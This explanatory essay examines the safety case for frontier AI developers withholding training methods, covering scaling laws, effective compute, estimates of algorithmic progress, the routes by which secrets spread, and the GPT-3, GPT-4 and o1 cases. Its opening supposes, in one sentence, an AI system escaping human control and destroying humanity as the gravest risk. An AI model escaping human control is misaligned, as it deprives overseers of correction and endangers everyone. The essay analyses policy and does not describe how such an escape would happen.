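# Catastrophic-Risk Arguments for Withholding Frontier AI Training Methods

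## Training methods and the safety reasons given for withholding them

Frontier AI models are those at or near the highest capability of their day, and the organisations that train them, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are called frontier developers. These companies sell access to their models and publish long reports on how well the models do in tests, but they publish little about how they made them. Much of the reason is commercial, as OpenAI has said. Some developers, and several writers outside the companies, also give a safety reason. They argue that a published method would help less careful organisations build dangerous systems and deprive a careful leader of the time it needs to make its own systems safe. The dangers they have in mind are catastrophic, and the most extreme is an AI system that escapes human control and destroys humanity.

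A training method, or recipe, is the information a developer would need to reproduce a model: its architecture, amount of compute, data preparation and training procedure. Withholding a method means choosing not to publish it, whether or not the developer sells or releases the model. OpenAI, for example, usually withholds its recipes while hundreds of millions of people use the resulting models.

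### What goes into a model

According to Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety* (2023), AI systems improve predictably through training data, computation and better algorithms. A recipe is a particular way of combining the three. For example, when OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it outlined parts of the model's recipe and listed what it was leaving out.

The architecture is the design of the neural network: what calculations it performs on its input, in what order, and with how many adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without knowing how it was trained. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says little about the architecture beyond calling it "Transformer-style". Google researchers had introduced the Transformer family of networks six years earlier, and by 2023 nearly every large language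 model belonged to it. OpenAI did not give GPT-4's size. The size of its predecessor, GPT-3, was public, and Anthropic's essay puts it at over 173 billion parameters.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, and researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). It matters so much because of a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. For GPT-4, OpenAI used the form

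L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows, and it falls ever more slowly towards a floor c that no amount of compute will get under. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without looking at any results from it, OpenAI estimated the curve from smaller models, some of which used as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy.

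The smaller models had to use the same methods as GPT-4, because a different method has a different curve relating loss to compute. A better method reaches the same loss with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a method yields per unit of compute. If a new method needs a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency triples, and a developer can train as though it had three times as many chips. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Chips are expensive, so a rival has good reason to want a better method, which it could learn for free from a published paper.

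Developers say less about training data than about any other part of the training recipe. OpenAI described GPT-4's training data only as publicly available data, such as internet text, and data it had licensed. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended this in an interview for Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* (2023), a report in The Verge. He said that training data "is technology" and that OpenAI withholds it for much the same reason as it withholds the number of parameters. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. Some critics suspected that OpenAI also withheld details of its data for fear of copyright lawsuits.

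Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model reasons and behaves. The main post-training technique OpenAI named for GPT-4 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and further training pushes it towards answers they would judge better. In *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (Kahn, 2023), OpenAI's Ryan Lowe said that this work took about six months after pretraining, that some of the feedback came from ChatGPT users, and that OpenAI also trained the model on simulated conversations written by GPT-4 itself. The model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF, so OpenAI credited its exam results mainly to pretraining.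 Since 2023, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason before they answer, and a post-training recipe is now more valuable than it was then.

Some of this is hard to pass on in a paper. A rival can read that OpenAI used feedback from ChatGPT users and still not have the users. Very large training runs cost too much to allow much trial and error on the model itself, so OpenAI built software and optimisation methods that behave predictably from small runs to large ones. A competitor who read a description of that software would still have to build it. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) notes that researchers often struggle to reproduce a neural network's results from the paper alone, because so much depends on the hardware and on tuning the settings of the training run. A full training method, as defined above, therefore includes much more than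 a typical research paper contains, even a detailed one.

### What a developer can disclose

Selling access to a model gives outsiders only its answers. OpenAI sold subscribers access to GPT-4 and sold it to businesses through a programming interface. It kept the weights on computers it controlled, where it could set terms of use and watch for violations. Customers can still learn something about a model by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a technique called distillation.

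Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer control their use, and anyone can download and run the model for good or bad purposes. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists hacking, harassment and advice on making bombs or bioweapons among the possible uses. It also reports the reply that bad people will get such models anyway, while good people can use them for defence. People who have the weights can run and adapt the model, but the weights do not include the training data or the procedure that produced them. A developer can also publish its training methods while restricting the weights. Early in 2023, Meta published a paper on how it had trained LLaMA but gave the weights only to researchers it approved, until somebody leaked them online.

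A published training method does no harm or good until someone with chips, engineers and money uses it to train a model. But it stays useful longer than a set of weights, because anyone who learns a better way to train one model can use it on the next, and on a larger scale than the original developer did.

Progress figures show how capable a developer's models are without showing how it made them. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile of human test-takers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th. The clearest example is OpenAI's scaling-law graph, which plots loss against training compute, with the compute axis rescaled so that GPT-4 sits at 1. Readers can see how accurate the prediction was, but not how much compute OpenAI used. Rivals can still learn from such figures what is possible and how far behind they are.

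A developer has many more choices than open or closed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom started from this point in what was, as far as he knew, the first academic treatment of the subject. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes openness as having several dimensions, since a laboratory can be more or less open about its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Even the laboratories that published most freely at the time could have been far more open, for example by letting outsiders follow research conversations through webcams and microphones.

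He also judged each kind of openness separately. He thought openness about goals and governance was generally welcome, and openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it did not lead to too much openness of other kinds. Openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare, but it might also intensify the race between developers. Openness about science and source code worried him most in the long run, because sharing methods brings competitors closer together. Early publication might be harmless if the information would have spread anyway before the dangerous stage, but a laboratory that keeps the option of closing later cannot also present its openness as a binding promise to share.

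The proviso about spillover is harder to satisfy than it looks. Anthropic generally does not publish research that makes systems more capable, but does publish work on making them helpful, honest and harmless. RLHF falls in the second group, yet it is also one of the techniques that turned language models into commercial products. Anthropic acknowledges a continuing dispute over whether it "really" was safety research. If developers are to publish safety research and withhold capabilities research, someone has to decide such cases, and a developer that decides them has an interest in the answer.

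### The safety reason in its authors' words

The argument for withholding training methods predates any model that could plausibly have justified it. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on the blog Slate Star Codex, responded to the founding of OpenAI, which had just promised to make its work available to everyone. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who does not bother. If Dr. Good publishes his findings, the most careless person in the world sets the pace. Alexander saw a trade-off, because openness also guards against one group monopolising AI. His case against openness depended on AI improving in a sudden leap and being hard to control.

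The essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind, sent it to Elon Musk, and Sutskever answered it on 2 January 2016 in an email that Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints from the court case between Musk and Sam Altman. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup", with Altman and Greg Brockman copied. OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange to show that Musk had known its mission did not require open-sourcing advanced AI. Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", a reason unrelated to safety.

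OpenAI's *Charter* (2018) made the private view public. OpenAI expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety research would become more important. It also worried that a late race towards artificial general intelligence would leave no time for precautions, and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to building it before OpenAI did. OpenAI has since revised its principles, and index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the 2026 document contains much less about general intelligence.

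In March 2023, Anthropic gave a somewhat different reason, saying that it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up AI progress. This concern is more about the pace of the whole field than about any careless rival. Anthropic had also trained a first version of Claude, its main model, in spring 2022 and held it back, using it for safety research before offering it to the public. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* claims that Anthropic's leaders gave the impression that they would not push the frontier and then released models that did.

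A week after Anthropic's essay, OpenAI published its GPT-4 report. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for giving no further details of the training method, without explaining how much weight each carried. Sutskever told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became able to do a great deal of harm. He also said of OpenAI's earlier sharing, "Flat out, we were wrong."

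That last remark seems odd given the 2016 email, in which he already planned for OpenAI to become less open and called openness the right strategy for the meantime. By 2023, his view of the risk may have changed less than OpenAI's situation, since the time he had planned for had arrived and the company had many competitors. He also told Kahn that competition was the primary reason for withholding methods and that safety was a reason for the future. At Google, too, the reported motive was commercial. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, relying on the Washington Post, described a new policy of letting Google's researchers publish only after the company had used their findings in products.

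The safety argument can hold even if a company has mixed motives, because withholding a training method for profit can still keep it from someone dangerous. But the argument also depends on how the company will use any advantage it gains, and its motives affect that.

### The argument as four premises

None of these writers sets the case out step by step. Put together, though, their statements come to this:

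1. Withholding a training method slows its spread to other developers.
2. Slower spread keeps dangerous capability out of less cautious hands for longer.
3. The leading developer gets a longer lead and faces weaker competition, and it uses both for safety.
4. These gains exceed what withholding costs.

The safety argument depends on withholding slowing the spread of a method. If rivals work the method out for themselves within weeks, or hire someone who knows it, there is no gain to weigh. Bostrom listed the movement of staff and interns between companies as an important channel for ideas, and noted that copying an idea takes time and effort even when its originator publishes it. Withholding therefore adds only the difference between the delay when a method is kept secret and the delay when it is published, which could be small.

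Withholding training methods could keep capability from careless developers and give the leader time. These benefits are separate, and the case for withholding could survive the loss of either if the other were large enough. The first benefit addresses proliferation, the spread of the ability to build dangerous models to more developers or states. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* raises this concern about OpenAI's early openness, arguing that sharing results makes it easier to create close competitors, some of which may care less about safety. Who could become a close competitor depends on compute as much as on knowledge. Sutskever's email described an unscrupulous person with "access to overwhelming amount of hardware", and few people have that much. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, also began his reply to Alexander with the scale of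 computing resources he expected the first human-level AI to need.

A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. It has safety value because, as Bostrom argued, a developer in a very close race cannot pause without losing its place. But withholding methods lengthens the lead of any developer that does it. In Alexander's story Dr. Good holds the secret, but the same secrecy would protect Dr. Amoral from more careful competitors, and a developer's belief that it is the careful one is weak evidence that it is. A developer can also use a longer lead to sell more or to train the next model sooner just as easily as to work on safety.

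The case for withholding a method should rest only on marginal risk, the harm that disclosure adds beyond what people could already do without it. Withholding also hampers outside research and concentrates power in a few companies, and these harms should be weighed against that risk. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for sharing less but that individual companies should not be the ones to decide.

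There are two main objections to withholding training methods on safety grounds. The first is that published methods matter little to malicious users, since a criminal or terrorist who could never afford to train a frontier model gains far more from access to a finished one. The second is that secrecy hampers safety research, because outsiders who don't know how a developer made a model are less able to find where it will fail and suggest repairs. Sutskever himself granted that there was "merit" in the related idea that opening models up helps people develop safeguards.

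## What a withheld method is worth to another developer

Researchers usually express the value of a better method as an amount of compute.

### Effective compute

The formula is

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a rival has enough compute for a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and learns a method three times as efficient as its own. It can now train a model that would previously have taken 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Or it can train the model it had already planned with about 7 × 10^25 FLOP and use the rest of its chips for something else.

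Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that, under a widely used scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. Tripling a rival's effective compute would therefore remove only about a sixth of its model's errors, and the rival would need about four threefold gains in a row to halve them.

### How fast methods improve

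Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, along with each model's size and amount of training text. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each word of text became more effective at a constant yearly rate as methods improved. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The estimate covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models appeared. Running the trend over nine years gives a 22,000-fold gain, but the researchers did not find a gain that large anywhere in their data.

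A newer estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and two researchers at Google DeepMind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, the researchers needed families of models that one developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. The researchers used these to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when the recipe stays the same, and credited any further improvement in the best models to better methods. Their central estimate is a gain of about sixfold a year from better methods, but the range runs from 1 to 50. Two of the families imply fourfold and fivefold gains and the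 third implies twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

Their figures also allow a rough conversion of the threefold gain into time. Tripling a model's compute adds about 0.18 points on their scale, and the best models were gaining about 0.55 points a year. A rival that learned a method three times as efficient would therefore gain the equivalent of about four months of progress at the frontier. Separate estimates for the three LLaMA families range from three to five months.

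The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk from AI, instead estimated how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the team grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. At each score level, it fitted a trend line through the models that had set a new low for training compute. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. After considering other studies, the team estimated a 20-fold annual decline, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

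These results are very unstable, since the rate at individual levels of the index ran from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year. Ho and colleagues had tried much the same method in an appendix, got a median of about tenfold, and considered it unreliable. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, made their successors look efficient. Removing both lowered the average from about 60-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because newer models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks. But the critic's forecast for the following year implied roughly a 13-fold fall in the compute needed, not far from MIRI's median.

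Anson Ho, who led both Epoch studies, later reviewed this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and called it "pretty shoddy". His best guess for all of training, including post-training, was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a lower 2025 guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

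Ho also admitted that his 2024 study made a "clearly false" assumption, that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Estimates of this kind measure how fast the whole field improves. Withholding protects the gap between the leader's methods and a rival's, which none of these studies measured. If methods improve sixfold a year, a leader two months ahead gets only about 1.35 times as much from each chip as its rival, while a leader a full year ahead gets six times as much.

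### Why catching up is cheaper than leading

The first developer to reach a new capability has to find out by experiment what works, and may need a very large training run if returns to compute diminish at the frontier. A follower can learn from a finished model.

Distillation is the most direct way to do this, and it can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capability of the model it was distilled from while using about 3% of the compute. A rival can distill a model without knowing how its developer trained it, as long as the developer sells access. Withholding the method does not prevent this, although a developer can refuse to sell to its competitors. MIRI mentions press reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's staff from Claude.

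Distillation lowers the cost of matching an existing model, but it does not give the follower a way to surpass it. A rival that wants to overtake the leader needs better methods or more compute.

This weakens the case for secrecy that rests on MIRI's high figures. The figures suggest that followers can quickly turn small amounts of compute into strong models, which is the main fear about proliferation. But MIRI deliberately counted distilled models, which is reasonable because followers will use whatever help existing models can give them. Some of the catching up it measured would therefore have happened even if the leaders had published nothing.

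### What each kind of information saves

When a developer announces a result but withholds the method, rivals still learn that the result is possible. That removes much of the risk from trying to match it, since a company can spend heavily on an approach if it knows that some approach works. A developer cannot hide that the result is possible while selling the model.

A rival also wants to know which direction worked, and this can be very valuable even though it may take only a sentence to say. Scaling laws are the best-documented case. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published a law implying that developers should put most of their extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more training text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and training text should grow together, a correction named Chinchilla after the model they trained to test it. Ho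 and colleagues calculated in 2024 that this correction alone cuts the compute needed for a frontier model by a factor of two to four. A rival could apply it without any new hardware. If DeepMind had kept it secret, developers who trusted the earlier law would have kept wasting at least half of their compute until they found the mistake.

Other methods are worth less than their reputation suggests. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parts and uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have more parameters without doing more arithmetic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) puts the compute gain at about twofold, based on earlier studies. GPT-4 was rumoured to use this design, whose basic idea was already public. If the rumour was right, that part of OpenAI's secret was worth about as much as a doubling of compute to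 a rival that had not thought of using the design.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards correct answers, was worth more. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models matched a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although the models cost much more to run. But a rival can use the method only if it has a good pretrained model, perhaps an open-weight one. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that the technique began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to get some answers right without it. A model that always fails never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Epoch AI similarly argues that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2.

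Knowing what failed could save a rival even more, and papers seldom report it. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A developer can only find out which ones fail by running large experiments, which a rival with a list of the failures could skip. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* similarly argued that the successes presented neatly in papers come from a great deal of trial and error, which would not have happened without cheap compute.

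Exact settings save another developer a smaller search. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each step of training moves the weights. A rate that is too high can make the run unstable, and one that is too low wastes compute. Working code saves engineering time, especially in large runs, where memory and the connections between chips become limits. It also contains all the small choices that its developers did not think worth mentioning.

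### Skill that a paper leaves out

Some of a developer's knowledge is tacit, meaning its engineers learned it by doing the work and could not write all of it down. There is little direct evidence on how much this matters in frontier training, because the people with the most experience work for companies that publish little. The closest evidence comes from outsiders who have tried to rebuild published models.

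Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with seven generations of public recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025. When they trained their version of GPT-3 on the Pile, a public collection of text, its training updates had sudden jumps in size. They also had to search for good learning rates for every recipe except OLMo-2, and called this kind of tuning "a fine art". For OLMo-2, they used the best settings for small models, which its developer, Ai2, had published as part of the recipe.

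The OLMo-2 case suggests that some apparently tacit knowledge is just knowledge that nobody has bothered, or wanted, to publish. Such knowledge can still take years to find. Gundlach and colleagues found it "nearly impossible" to scale up Transformers using an older training algorithm called SGD with more than 128 examples at a time. Most researchers, though competent and familiar with the public papers, had long believed, wrongly, that SGD was inherently worse for Transformers than its usual replacement, Adam. A 2025 study then found settings that nearly closed the gap.

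All these experiments were tiny by frontier standards, and large runs fail in more ways than small ones. A team that has never trained a large model probably gains less from a paper than the publishing lab's closest competitors do, because the competitors already have the skills needed to use it. For them, a short description may be enough. This weakens the most alarming argument for withholding, that anyone who reads the paper can build the model, but it doesn't weaken the concern about close races.

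### Whether compute or method is the bottleneck

In the formula above, compute and the efficiency of the method multiply, so a threefold better method triples a developer's effective compute whether it has many chips or few. Withheld methods may still matter little if compute is what limits developers. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study gives this some support, attributing 60 to 95% of the improvement in language models to larger training runs and only 5 to 40% to better algorithms. Those figures describe past progress, though, and compute would be a bottleneck in the stronger sense only if a method were worth less to a developer with less compute.

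Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that published innovations partly duplicate one another's benefits. They first trained small models and removed the innovations one at a time to see how much more compute each model then needed. Most innovations saved less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the Transformer, saved a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the kind of network that many language models used before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

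They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The researchers extended these curves to the compute developers used in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The switch to Transformers accounted for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else the researchers counted contributed a factor of about 2.6.

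If this is right, most individual methods are worth little to a rival, but a few are worth an enormous amount to one with enough compute. Both of the major breakthroughs were public. A developer that wanted to withhold only the next one might struggle to recognise it, since such methods can look unimpressive in small experiments.

However, the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI points out that the researchers extrapolated their results across five orders of magnitude. They also left out reinforcement learning and relied on other people's estimates for data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large training runs but suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because their runs were getting larger. A developer with a fixed amount of compute might look for methods that get more out of small runs,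 as academic laboratories already do to some extent. In that case, the frontier developers' secrets would not be the methods it needs.

Patel and Han also combined their seven recipes with seven public collections of training text, one for each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data were worth a 12-fold gain in compute, and six years of better architecture and training settings were worth 3.7-fold. These gains were mostly independent, so a rival that learned only how the leader chose its data would get most of the benefit of the data. Patel and Han think that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to tolerate worse text, and that improvements to the model matter more at scale because they keep huge runs from breaking down. A small developer might therefore gain most from a leaked data recipe, and a large one from a leaked architecture.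 Neither would get the data itself, on which developers now spend billions of dollars.

Recent progress also doesn't seem to come from compute alone. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likelier explanation. OpenAI attributes the unusually fast improvement in its models' text prediction in 2026 mainly to long-term research and compute, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

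Even if each secret is worth little, the effect could build up. In Fogelson and colleagues' model, a developer that never increases its spending still gains effective compute every year, because chips and methods improve for everyone. After t years its effective compute is

(g_a × g_h)^t × C₀

where C₀ is its starting effective compute, g_a is the yearly improvement in methods and data, and g_h is the yearly improvement in hardware. A frontier developer also multiplies its spending on compute each year, so its total grows faster. Everyone in the model shares the same g_a, and withholding is an attempt to end that sharing. If the leader's methods became three times as efficient each year and the follower's only twice, the leader would be 2.25 times ahead on methods alone after two years, and more than seven times ahead after five.

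How much this gap matters depends on the capability. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with a maximum, such as the share of a fixed set of tasks a model gets right, the follower eventually catches up as long as its effective compute keeps growing exponentially, because both developers end up near the maximum. Secrecy about methods can only postpone the danger if it comes from a model that can help a novice with one particular weapon. But if the danger grows with a capability that has no ceiling, such as the length of the projects a model can complete on its own, a gap in methods can last for as long as the leader keeps finding new ones.

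## How long withholding delays the spread of a method

A gap in methods lasts only until the follower learns the leader's method or finds another that works as well. Withholding can delay this but can't prevent it, and how long it does so depends on how many ways the follower has to learn the method.

### How an unpublished method gets out

Rivals often develop a withheld method independently. Frontier developers read the same papers, buy the same chips and run into the same problems, so two or three of them may be working on the same improvement at any given time.

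Researchers also change employers. Some leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI, while others leave universities for the companies with the most compute. A confidentiality agreement can stop them from taking documents, but they will still remember which approach worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with little compute can compete with the leaders, mentions gossip between researchers at different companies as another way methods spread.

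Leaks and theft can reveal more than a departing researcher remembers, because a stolen document may contain the exact settings.

Customers can learn something from the product itself by timing its responses, comparing prices and studying its answers. Epoch AI, for example, suggests from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Fast Company Middle East describes a cruder attempt, in which someone allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to work out what made it so powerful. Distillation can remove the need to know the method at all.

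Finally, another developer may find the same method and publish it. The method then becomes available to everyone at once, including developers who had no other way of getting it, and the original developer cannot control whether this happens.

### The routes as competing rates

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives each route a constant rate. A rate of 1.0 a year means that on any given day the route has about a 1 in 365 chance of succeeding. The rival gets the method by whichever route succeeds first, and if the routes are independent their rates add up:

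λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

mean delay = 1/λ

chance that the secret lasts t years = e^(−λt)

Commey's paper is about withheld weights, and its main result is about which groups a restriction delays, but the same arithmetic works for methods.

As an invented example, suppose a rival would rediscover a method at a rate of 1.0 a year, learn it from departing staff at 0.6 a year and read it in somebody else's paper at 0.8 a year. The total is 2.4 a year, so the mean delay is 1/2.4 of a year, or five months, and the chance that the secret lasts a year is e^(−2.4), about 9%. If the leader stopped all leaks through departing staff, the total would fall to 1.8, the mean delay would rise to 6.7 months, and the chance of lasting a year would rise to 17%.

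Departing staff would have been the first route to succeed in a quarter of cases, but closing that route completely adds only about seven weeks to the delay. If it had been the rival's only route, the mean delay would have been 20 months, and closing it would have kept the secret permanently. The benefit of any one precaution, including the decision not to publish, therefore depends on how many other routes stay open.

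Even a short expected delay has some value, because a laboratory can publish a withheld finding later but can't take back a published one. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues note this asymmetry in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review of how fields such as biosecurity handle dangerous information. They think it should count in favour of waiting when the risks are unclear.

### What constant rates hide

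Real rates change over time, and they jump when a developer announces a new capability, because rivals then know there is something to find. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the mile time that many people thought impossible until someone ran it.

Nobody knows the rates in advance either, which changes the expected delay. Suppose half of all secrets are easy to guess and get out at a rate of 4.0 a year, while the other half are hard to guess and get out at 0.8. The average rate is still 2.4, but the mean delay is now nine months, and 23% of secrets last a year. Nearly all of those are hard to guess, so a developer whose secret has held for a year can reasonably expect it to hold for much longer than a single constant rate would predict.

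The routes also affect one another. Commey's formula rules out shocks that hit several routes at once, such as a leak that leads every rival to start hiring the people it names. And a rival that loses one route can put more effort into the rest. Elsewhere in the paper, Commey does let each actor choose how hard to try, and those who value access more try harder and succeed sooner. By that reasoning, the most valuable secrets should last the shortest time, unless they are also harder to find.

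A rival that learns a method must still train a model with it. Epoch AI suggests allowing three months for a new training run, even if the rival learned the method on the day of release. If the run starts only after the rival has worked out the method, the two periods add up. The rival in the example would therefore have a model after three months if the leader published and after about eight if the leader withheld, so withholding adds about five months. In practice the two periods overlap, since a rival usually works out a method by training models with it.

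### GPT-3, a method OpenAI published

OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, size and training data in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. GPT-3 is therefore a useful baseline for how long copying takes when most of the method is public.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. For each model, Cottier estimated when its developer finished it, how much compute it took, what it cost and how many people worked on it, though many of the figures are best guesses. He counted a model as a replication only if its developer trained it from scratch with the same architecture and it scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.

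DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. The only other explicit attempt that Cottier knew of, by the volunteer collective EleutherAI, had not succeeded.

Compute was the main obstacle to replication. He estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed runs, and that Meta spent about $6 million two years later, when chips were better and more of the tools were public. The next obstacle was expertise. A team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of this size, and a team with less money needed more skill. Only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated the model with a total compute budget of $2 million, while about four experienced people would have been enough with $10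 million. Data was cheap by comparison, and most of the ideas were public.

Withholding the recipe would have made little difference to most of these developers, who couldn't afford to use it. It would have mattered most for Google and DeepMind, which already had the chips, engineers and data. According to Cottier, they were held back by not having realised how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with scale. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that most sped up its imitators, ahead of donated compute and open-source software. A company can therefore still speed up imitators by advertising a model whose recipe it withholds.

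Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, it would have taken six months for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the laws behind it, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. A constant rate of two discoveries a year gives the same six-month mean and a 5% chance of the secret lasting beyond 18 months, which matches the top of his range. It fits the bottom less well, implying a 15% chance of rediscovery in the first month, about three times what his interval allows, presumably because nobody can train a model of that size so quickly. He left out leaks and espionage, which didn't seem to have played any part.

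Developers had already tried delaying publication. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months after it could have been ready, and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, in both cases partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He believes both delays slowed the spread significantly, but he did not quantify the effect.

### GPT-4, a method that leaked

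OpenAI disclosed little about how it built GPT-4 when it released the model in March 2023, but purported details of the design and training were public within four months. In June the programmer George Hotz said in an interview that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model. In July the newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it said was the full design, with about 1.8 trillion parameters spread over 16 experts, along with estimates of the data, compute and cost. OpenAI did not confirm either account. Epoch AI now lists GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI had left off its scaling-law graph, as 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and rates the figure "Likely".

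The leak doesn't seem to have determined how quickly other developers caught up with GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus made a significant advance over GPT-4 in March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release. The first open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to match GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, more than a year after GPT-4's release. Meta did not copy the leaked architecture. It chose a conventional design without separate experts and used more compute than OpenAI is thought to have used.

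In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which scores 133 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4, and took less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. DeepSeek's methods were now better than the ones OpenAI had withheld, so learning those would have been of little use.

### o1, a method someone else published

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model. The company said it had used reinforcement learning but did not explain how. It also showed users only a summary of the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. The full text would have been ideal material for distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs.

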